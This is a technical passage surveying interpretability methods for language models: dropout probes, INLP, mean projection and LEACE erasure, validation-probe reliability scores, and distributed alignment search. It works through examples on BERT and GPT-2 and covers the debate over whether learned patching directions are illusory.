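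They also prevented the parent from seeing obstacles, which made it fail in about half of the trials. Edits that restored this information helped, often most at dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8. When both agents received corrupted observations, success rose from zero to 72% at a dropout rate of 0.7. The best rate depended on the network and the task.

### Does a probe that reads everything include what the model uses?

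Tucker and colleagues argue that a probe that uses every activation informative about syntax must also use the activations from which the model gets its syntactic information. This is true if "informative" covers combinations of neurons, such as the pair whose matching signs indicated a plural subject. But dropout only encourages a probe to read more inputs. In the noisy example, the probe reads both copies, but the model still gives the original verb the higher probability after the edit.

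A probe that reads everything informative will also read mere correlates. Suppose one neuron, z₁, encodes the number of the subject exactly, and another, z₃, encodes the number of the last noun before the verb. Each is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the two agree in 90% of training sentences, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary linear probe for the subject's number has weights of 1 and 0, because z₃ adds nothing to z₁. With α = 0.4, the best weights satisfy

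1.667w₁ + 0.8w₃ = 1

0.8w₁ + 1.667w₃ = 0.8

which gives about 0.48 for z₁ and 0.25 for z₃. Reversing this probe's score takes (1, 1) to (−1.39, −0.24), so the edit changes the sign of both neurons.

Suppose the model ignores the subject and chooses the verb based on the last noun, producing "are" with probability σ(4z₃). The ordinary probe's edit correctly has no effect, but the dropout probe's edit lowers the probability from 98% to 27%. A researcher relying on the dropout probe would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's number, so dropout can replace a false negative with a false positive.

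Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this kind of side effect in BERT. They edited the activation at the masked verb to change the subject's grammatical number in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". They then used separately trained probes to measure completeness (how fully the edit changed the subject's number) and selectivity (how little it changed the other noun's number), both scored from 0 to 1. The two nouns' grammatical numbers were correlated in the data for the probes that guided the edits, but not in the data for the probes that checked them.

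At BERT's last layer, the best of three gradient-based methods had a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.40. A linear method that moves the activation to the opposite side of several probes' decision boundaries scored higher on both, at 1.00 and 0.72. In layers 1 to 9, however, the gradient methods balanced the two better. Stronger edits generally increased completeness but reduced selectivity.

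Canby and colleagues also found that gradient edits affected BERT's verb choice most at strengths above the one that best balanced completeness and selectivity. A researcher who picks the dropout rate or edit strength with the largest effect may therefore be picking the one with the most side effects. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) recommends capping the size of gradient edits and choosing the cap by weighing completeness against selectivity.

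An edit can get a high completeness score without reaching the copy the model uses, because the probe that checks the edit may rely on the same copy as the probe that guided it. In the noisy example without dropout, a second probe trained on fresh data would also put nearly all its weight on z₂. The edit's completeness score would then be almost perfect, although the model's output barely changed.

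### L2 penalties and groups of probes

An L2 penalty spreads weight in a similar way, but it penalises every weight equally, while dropout penalises the weights on large inputs more. In the noisy example, an L2 penalty of 0.4 produces the same direction as a dropout rate of 0.4. But dropout cannot bring the ratio of w₂ to w₁ below 1.98, because the noisy copy has the larger average square. A very strong L2 penalty brings the ratio close to 1, which is the mean-difference direction in this example, and the edit then reverses both copies.

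The difference matters more when one copy has smaller activations than the other. Dropout, like standardising the activations, gives the smaller copy more weight, so the edit hardly changes the larger one. An L2 penalty on the original activations avoids this problem. Dropout would do better only if the model relied on the smaller copy.

Researchers can also train several probes on different subsets of neurons. Tucker and colleagues started from this idea and used dropout to approximate it with less compute. In the noisy example, one probe could read only z₁ and another only z₂. Averaging their scores gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1.98, so after an edit that reverses the average, the model still gives "are" a probability of 30%. The edit must reverse each probe's score separately to reach (−1, −1), where the probability falls to 2%.

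This works so well because each probe sees only one copy, but in a real activation the researcher doesn't know which neurons hold copies. Suppose the model uses one neuron and five others hold cleaner copies. A random half of the neurons then has a 1/64 chance of including the used copy and none of the cleaner ones. Of a hundred probes trained on random halves, only one or two would have to rely on the used copy. Requiring all hundred to change their predictions also increases the risk of editing correlates or leaving the range of real activations. Tucker and colleagues compared dropout probes only with ordinary ones, so their experiments don't show whether penalties or groups of probes would work better.

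### Tests on models after BERT

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, used dropout probes on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL, which predict each word from the words before it. They tested the models on sentence openings such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of the next clause, as in "the party went on". They edited the activations towards one reading and measured the probability the model gave each continuation.

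One of the three kinds of probe that Eisape and colleagues tested changed the predictions as expected. Its effect was strongest at layer 2 of the smaller model, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely. The paper gives this as 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is about 2.1 nats, or 3 bits. Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms. They used a dropout rate of 0.4 for the edits and report that high dropout improved the results, but they give no figures comparing probes trained with and without dropout. Two of them had worked on the original dropout study, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on a model newer than BERT.

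Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested gradient edits on small GPT-2-style models trained to do arithmetic. One model calculated the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Probes could read a² with 100% accuracy, and other interventions indicated that the model used it. The gradient edits changed the probe's prediction every time, but they made the model give the corresponding answer only 1% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

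Redundancy alone does not explain this type of failure. If an edit changed only an unused copy, the model should keep its original answer. Lepori and colleagues measured this in a second arithmetic model, which kept its answer in only about 2% of cases, even when the edited variable was irrelevant to the task. They concluded that the edits worked like adversarial examples, changing the probe's prediction and disrupting the model without giving the variable a new value. The edits had changed the activations in ways that affected the model's answer, but not along the encoding it used for the calculation.

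## What does erasing a property show about its use?

If a model gets worse at its task after researchers erase a property from its activations, it may have been using the property. If it does not get worse, either the model ignores the property or the erasure missed the information that the model uses.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test what BERT needs to predict words. They erased a grammatical property from each word's last-layer activation and had BERT's output step predict the word from what remained. Before the erasure, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time, because the input in this version of the test still contained it.

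For the erasure they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an algorithm from *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe direction from every activation. A property with many labels has one direction per label, and the algorithm removes them all.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat until new probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

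One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly capture the property. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of the guessing baseline, and by then they had often removed hundreds of the 768 dimensions. Such a large edit could damage BERT whichever property it targeted, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

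| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 labels) | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
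| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use, since erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions. When the researchers erased it from masked words, BERT's accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. For example, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". The drop to 7% after erasing grammatical role is much weaker evidence, because INLP removed all but 30 of the dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful.

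Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy isn't correlated with a property's importance. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible, but their table gives −0.09, which fits the reported p-value of 0.871. The conclusion depends on how one measures accuracy and importance. If importance is measured as how much more damage erasing the property does than random removal, the correlation is about 0.6. If accuracy is instead measured as improvement over guessing, its correlation with the total damage is about 0.8. Six properties are too few to settle this. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, because probes found them easily but erasing them did no harm.

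However, this applies only to the last layer. With masked words, erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers lowered BERT's accuracy most, so the last layer may not need this information because earlier layers have already used it.

The researchers also checked whether later layers could recover an erased property. When they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The researchers offer no single explanation, but INLP leaves non-linear information in place, and attention heads can bring in information from other tokens.

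### Erasing the difference between averages

INLP removes the directions its probes find, which is an indirect way to make the average activation the same for every label. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the logistic loss.

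To see why, let m₁ be the average activation for plural subjects and m₀ the average for singular ones. A linear probe with weights w and bias b has an average score of w·m₁ + b for plural subjects and w·m₀ + b for singular ones. If the loss is convex, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the average loss. So when m₁ = m₀, no linear probe beats the best constant score. When the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along their difference does beat it under the logistic loss.

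In the earlier noisy example, the model reads the noisier copy, z₁, but the best probe has weights (1, 100). The first round of INLP changes a typical plural activation from (1, 1) to (0.99, −0.01), and the model still gives "are" a probability of 98%. A new probe can read grammatical number from what remains with 84% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round. This round erases the copy that the model uses along with everything else, leaving (0, 0) for every input.

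Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed as a replacement for INLP, removes the mean-difference direction instead. In the example this is (1, 1), and removing it leaves half the difference between the neurons:

z′ = ((z₁ − z₂)/2, (z₂ − z₁)/2)

The two copies of number cancel, and only noise is left. A single step has erased both copies.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also equalises the averages but changes the activations as little as possible. For a property with two labels, its formula reduces to

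z′ = z − (w·(z − m)/(w·d))d

where m is the overall average, d is the difference between the class averages, and w is the best least-squares probe. The probe estimates how much of the property an activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along d. In the example this gives

z′ = z − ((z₁ + 100z₂)/101) × (1, 1)

Like mean projection, LEACE maps (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the model's probability of "are" falls to 50%. But LEACE preserves more of the unrelated variation in z₁. The average squared change is 2.0 with LEACE, 2.5 with mean projection and 3.0 with two rounds of INLP.

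Both methods therefore change any copy whose average differs between the labels, even if a probe would give that copy almost no weight. They do so only within the activation that the researcher edits, and they miss non-linear information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that a non-linear classifier can still recover a property after linear erasure. In the earlier example of two neurons whose signs match for plural subjects, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and the model would still use grammatical number.

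Even a linear classifier can be accurate when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for singular subjects, while for plural subjects it is 1 in three cases out of four and −3 in the fourth. Both averages are 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC and also points out that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it.

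Errors in the estimated averages can leave much of the property behind in new data. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated activations of 1,024 numbers each, in which a single number determined the label. A new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88 after mean projection fitted to 100 examples, and 0.57 after mean projection fitted to 8,000. The simulation contained only one copy of the property, so a probe that succeeds after erasure does not prove that a second copy exists.

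Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found similar leftover information in three language models after erasing traits such as sycophancy. They used separate examples to fit the erasure, train new probes and test those probes. The probes' balanced accuracy averaged 89% before any edit, 66% after LEACE and 67% after INLP had removed 20 directions. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Each erasure was fitted on only 120 examples, so estimation error could explain much of the remaining accuracy.

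### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

If INLP removes much more than the property, the accuracy drops found in the original amnesic probing experiments should shrink under a more precise method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this on three of the six properties. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure. The table gives its accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions.

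| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In this replication, INLP needed 765 projections to erase the 45 parts of speech, almost as many as the activation has dimensions. Removing that many random directions did even more damage, so the comparison gave no evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 45 directions. Removing 45 random directions was harmless, so the damage from erasing the property was easy to see. Erasing grammatical role still hurt BERT, but it lowered BERT's score by 7 to 15 points instead of the 87 points in the original study.

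Most of INLP's damage probably came from removing more than the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* had already reported that most of INLP's effects on word vectors came after linear probes could no longer read the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated the original study's check of giving the model the correct labels after the erasure and retraining its output step. If the erasure removed only the property, this should restore the model's accuracy. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP. The extra training makes these figures hard to compare with the original 94%, but all three methods were checked with it.

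Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because they did not have access to the original data. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that BERT encodes but does not seem to use in its last layer, and the evidence for this still depends on INLP.

### The number of INLP rounds

It is tempting to treat the number of rounds as a count of the copies in an activation. Jin and colleagues show that this doesn't work. They start with two independent, normally distributed quantities, S and N, where the label is the sign of S. The activation is

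x = (S + aN, N)

For any value of a, one direction recovers S, since x₁ − ax₂ = S, and removing one direction erases the label. The choice of a only mixes the coordinates, and a later layer could undo the mixing exactly. But INLP stops after one round when a = 0 and needs two for any other value.

When a = 1, the best probe has weights (1, −1), which recover S. INLP removes this direction and leaves the perpendicular direction (1, 1), along which the activation is x₁ + x₂ = S + 2N. This sum is still correlated with S, so its sign predicts the label with 65% accuracy and INLP starts a second round. Mean projection needs only one step. N has the same average for both labels, so the class averages differ only in x₁, and setting x₁ to zero leaves N, which contains no information about the label.

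The number of INLP rounds can also be lower than the number of copies. With two exact copies, z = (a, a), INLP removes both in one round if the probe weights them evenly. If the probe puts all its weight on one copy, INLP takes two rounds, even though both copies hold the same quantity.

Jin and colleagues found the same sensitivity in V-JEPA2, a model trained on video. They probed its activations for whether a hand was touching an object, then stretched and squeezed the activations along different directions in a way that a later layer could reverse. Removing ten directions lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.60 in the original coordinates, but only to 0.79 after moderate stretching. Rotating the activations made no difference. This happens because INLP projects at right angles, and stretching changes which directions are at right angles. The number of rounds stays the same if researchers measure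 angles in a way that changes with the coordinates, for example by using the covariance of the activations. The number then describes the procedure consistently, but it still doesn't count the copies of a feature.

### When erasing the answer changes little

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied amnesic probing to a task where the factors that determine the answer are known. A model had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed in one noun phrase. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The answer depends on the lexical relation between the phrases (whether the new one is more general, more specific or unrelated) and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference.

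The researchers edited the final vector that the model passes to its classifier, the part that chooses the answer. In a version of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, INLP gave these results:

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in task accuracy (from 79.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
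| Both combined | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct answer | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

Amnesic probing would normally lead us to conclude that the model uses neither of the two properties that determine the answer. The model might have learned a shortcut that happens to give the right answer, although Rozanova and colleagues think this is unlikely. But a shortcut can't explain the last row. The classifier reads only the edited vector and was still right 78% of the time, so the vector must have contained enough information to choose the answer after INLP had supposedly erased that information.

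Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few directions from a large and highly redundant vector. Linear redundancy is an incomplete explanation, because INLP is meant to continue until new linear probes fail. If the classifier was linear, as they describe it, a well-trained probe should have been able to find the information it used. The probes may have missed this information, for instance because the remaining differences were small compared with other variation. Alternatively, the classifier may have used non-linear information. This is plausible unless the researchers had replaced RoBERTa's standard classifier, which contains a hidden layer with a non-linear function.

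The result also differed between models. In another RoBERTa model, which had received different additional training, erasing the answer lowered task accuracy from 80.2% to 63.7%. In a RoBERTa model that did poorly on the task, erasing the lexical relation raised accuracy by 9 points. INLP could therefore change a model's answers, but a lack of change was not reliable evidence that the model did not use the erased property.

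The random comparison didn't help here because removing a few random directions from such a large vector had no effect. A harmless erasure therefore looked the same as a harmless random edit.

Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP's probes found and sets everything else to zero. Task accuracy rose sharply as they added directions from probes for the answer or the combined properties, and almost as sharply with those for lexical relation. It rose not much faster with directions for the type of context than with random ones.

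The two tests are more informative together than either is alone. In the noisy example, erasing the first probe direction leaves the model's probability of "are" at 98%, and keeping only that direction gives 51%. The direction is neither necessary nor sufficient, as expected of a copy that the model ignores. If the model instead reads the average of two exact copies and the probe reads the second, erasing the second copy gives 88%, and so does keeping only it. The results for lexical relation resemble this case more closely, which suggests that the classifier can use what the probes found but doesn't depend on it.

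That interpretation needs some caution, because keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy. This could result from a single strong direction as well as from extreme redundancy. Suppose the vector is a·u, where u has length 1 and the classifier's score is the component along u. Keeping only the component along a random direction r of length 1 changes the score from a to a(u·r)². The score shrinks but keeps its sign, so a classifier with a cut-off at zero gives the same answer.

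### Damage to correlated properties

Erasing a property can also harm a model that never used it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe may rely on other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

For example, let one neuron, n, encode the subject's number and another, t, encode the verb's tense. There are four activations (n, t):

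- plural subjects: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- singular subjects: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The sign of n always gives the right label. A probe that reads only n separates the classes with a margin of 1, where the margin is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest activation. A probe with equal weights on n and t has a margin of √2, so training with the logistic loss eventually leads to equal weights.

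Erasing this probe's direction takes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and takes (3, −1) to (2, −2). A model that uses only tense then has no information about tense in half of the examples. The next INLP round removes the remaining direction, which leaves no information at all. The model's performance collapses, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using number. Mean projection avoids this error here because the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it removes n and leaves t unchanged.

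In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation between the property and the task label increased. Eventually the classifier could only guess. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it treats a drop in performance as evidence of use. Removing random directions won't expose this error, because it doesn't target the correlated feature. Restoring the property's correct labels is a better check, since in the example, giving the model the subject's number would not restore the tense.

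He and colleagues show that a correlation between the property and the model's task creates a problem even for methods that equalise averages. Let p₁ be the average edited activation when the correct answer is yes, and p₀ the average when it is no. Suppose the erasure is so thorough that the property makes no difference to either average. If the answer is yes for a share π₁ of the examples with the property and a share π₀ of those without it, the difference between the property's two class averages is

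(π₁ − π₀)(p₁ − p₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. If the property and the answer are correlated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so p₁ must equal p₀ and linear information about the answer is lost too. An erasure that keeps some linear information about the answer must therefore leave the property linearly readable among examples with the same answer.

They demonstrated this with chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A classifier for the tube nevertheless did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which could be mistaken for successful erasure. In amnesic probing, LEACE can therefore damage performance by removing information about the answer, while leaving information about the property that the model could still use.

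### Checking an erasure with separate probes

Canby and colleagues call the separately trained probes with which they measure completeness and selectivity "validation probes", and apply them to the edited activations without further training. Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which for a property with two labels is the difference between the probabilities they give to either label. For an erased property with k labels,

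completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ(validation probe's prediction, equal probabilities)

For a counterfactual edit, completeness (C) is 1 − δ, where δ is the distance between a validation probe's prediction and complete certainty about the new label. Selectivity (S) is one minus the change in the prediction of a validation probe for another property, scaled so that the largest possible change gives zero. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is near zero if the probe for the edited property was confident in the old label, because completeness is then near zero.

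For edits to the subject's number at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, the scores were:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
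| INLP | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions that must be removed to stop a linear classifier from predicting the property. The two erasure methods were the least reliable in nearly all earlier layers.

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, so probe quality can't explain the gap between the two methods. AlterRep moves an activation to the other side of each probe's boundary, whereas INLP removes the activation's component along the probe directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure creates activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

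This also makes the low completeness of erasure hard to interpret. A score of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two labels an average probability of about 83%. But the probe could be that confident and still be right only half the time, in which case its predictions would contain no information about number. Training a new probe on the erased activations, as Razdan and Balamurugan did, measures the remaining information more directly. A fixed validation probe instead shows how a component that has not adapted to the edit might respond, and the rest of BERT has not adapted either.

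Canby and colleagues argue that the criticism by Kumar and colleagues rests on tests of whether a model could use a property after further training, whereas researchers who study an existing model want to know whether it already uses the property. They also point out that the criticism was based only on linear erasure, and that counterfactual edits were more reliable in their own experiments.

The reply answers only part of the objection. Kumar and colleagues were worried about damage to correlated properties. Selectivity measures how well a method avoids that damage, and INLP scored slightly higher on it than AlterRep and about twice as high as the gradient methods. The counterfactual edits were more reliable because they were more complete. If a probe for number also relies on tense, a counterfactual edit that uses the probe will reverse part of the tense, where erasure would remove it.

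## Does a successful edit prove that the used copy was found?

An edit that misses the copy a model uses may leave the output unchanged, but it can also change the output as if it had reached that copy. This can happen when the edit creates a signal that the model never produces on real inputs but that its later layers respond to. The risk is greater when researchers choose the edit for its effect on the output.

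### Patching along one direction

Patching along a direction replaces only the part of an activation that lies along that direction with its value for another input. Let b be the activation for the current input, a the activation for the other input, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Its component along v now has the other input's value, and everything at right angles to v stays the same.

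The direction v can come from a probe, but researchers can also learn it from the effect of the patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the usual method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts with a hypothesis that predicts the output after a patch. For example, if the model stores the subject's number and uses it to choose the verb, patching from an input with a plural subject should make the verb plural. DAS rotates the axes of the activation, patches one or more of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the remaining coordinates include a part that doesn't affect behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale*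 (2023) introduced a later version that also learns how many coordinates to patch.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the output matches the prediction. Even when the score is perfect, it can be unclear what the patched part encodes. In the original experiments, DAS found an encoding of whether one word entails another that scored perfectly, but the researchers could break that encoding down into the identities of the two words.

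DAS only partly solves the problem of unused copies. Editing an unused copy by itself never changes the output, so training does not favor selecting it alone. But an unused copy can help change the output when the patch combines it with something else.

### An edit that leaves the used copy alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

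h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network computes its output from the third unit. The first unit is an exact copy of the third that the network never uses. The second has a large output weight but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it "dormant".

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, and we patch along the sum of the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

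v·a − v·b = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2

b′ = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is the same as if we had patched the third unit:

| What we patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

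In the last row, the used copy still has its old value of 1. The patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and adds half of it to h₂, which the output reads. A probe on h₁ would have been perfectly accurate, but an edit to h₁ alone would have failed. Including the dormant unit h₂ in the direction makes the edit succeed, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally carries x along this direction. If the direction makes an angle α with h₁, the patch changes h₂ by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the two units are mixed equally.

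Replacing both units completely, as in the fifth row, changes nothing. So if h₁ and h₂ belonged to one block and h₃ carried x past it, patching the whole block would have no effect, but patching one direction inside it would have the full effect.

### A feed-forward direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. Their sentences were like the earlier one, in which the right answer is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". A group of attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signals whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. They paired each sentence with one in which the first two names swap places. The right answer is still "Mary", but the swap reverses the position signal, so transferring the reversed signal should make the model favour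 "John".

Their main measure compares the gap between the logits of the right name and the repeated name before and after the patch:

decrease = 1 − (gap after the patch / gap before the patch)

A decrease of 100% makes the model favor neither name, and a larger one makes it favor the wrong name. A negative value means the patch made the model favor the right name more strongly. They used DAS to find one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The test sentences used names, places and a template that did not occur in training. The table gives the average decrease and, in brackets, the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

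| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | −8% (0.0%) |
| Residual stream | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. The learned direction lay partly in this unread space, and without that part it lost most of its effect. Like h₁ in the three-unit network, the unread part distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did. When the researchers replaced the block's entire activation with its activation for the other sentence, the model became slightly more confident in the right name.

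They also trained DAS on a block with random weights and added the change in that block's output to the real block's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit gap even more than the original direction had. An edit can therefore have a large effect even if the block has learned nothing about the task. The problem also occurred with more than one direction. A learned set of 100 directions reduced the gap by 62%, but by only 17% when the researchers patched the read and unread parts of those directions separately.

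Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the signal as input, so some unread direction will usually vary with it. The output weights can also produce almost any change in the residual stream, so some direction will have the desired effect. DAS only has to combine these two directions.

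They judged the residual-stream direction to be faithful to the model's computation. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later head, so they counted as read only the 192 dimensions that three name movers use to decide where to attend. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions hardly reduced its effect. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads known to send the position signal differed in their contribution along the direction between the two name orders.

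In a second experiment, they patched facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching a single direction in a feed-forward block could change the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction or patched the whole block. They also proved that a small change to the block's weights can have the same effect as such a patch. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

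### Is the effect an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

They first point out that the test of removing the unread part can reject a direction that really does the work. In the three-unit network, the working unit splits into an unread and a read part:

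(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part is unread because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the second part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the working unit appears to lose 80% of its effect.

This loss occurs only because the second part has a length of 0.45 instead of 1. The patch formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference and once to apply it, so shortening the direction to 0.45 reduces the effect to 0.45², or 20%. When rescaled to length 1, the same part changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues did rescale, and claim that rescaling makes the apparent loss larger. In fact, rescaling removes the loss completely.

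Even with rescaling, however, the test can't distinguish the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the working unit in this network. The output is a single number, so the network reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the read part of every direction lies along it. The misleading direction therefore keeps its full effect after rescaling, just as the working unit does. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the working unit. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers and different directions can have different read parts.

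Another dispute is about the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes of the three-unit network so that one of them lies along (1, 1, 0), that axis both varies with x and affects the output. Of the other two axes, one varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but doesn't vary with x. The misleading direction and the working unit have therefore swapped roles, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the sum x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways, and see no reason to call only one of them real.

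For GPT-2, this would mean that the feed-forward block contains two position signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because every block between the two groups of heads would need its own cancelling pair, and so would blocks with random weights. They also argue that heads and feed-forward blocks do different kinds of work, so the boundaries between them are more meaningful than an arbitrary choice of axes.

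Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the feed-forward direction produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task with about 91% accuracy. In their own work on a larger model, DAS had reached about 85% even on unfamiliar inputs, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a single component can matter without changing the prediction by itself. This direction could have misled a researcher who relied on the logit gap, but not one who relied on accuracy. The objection is also weaker for the factual experiment, where the patches did change the model's answers.

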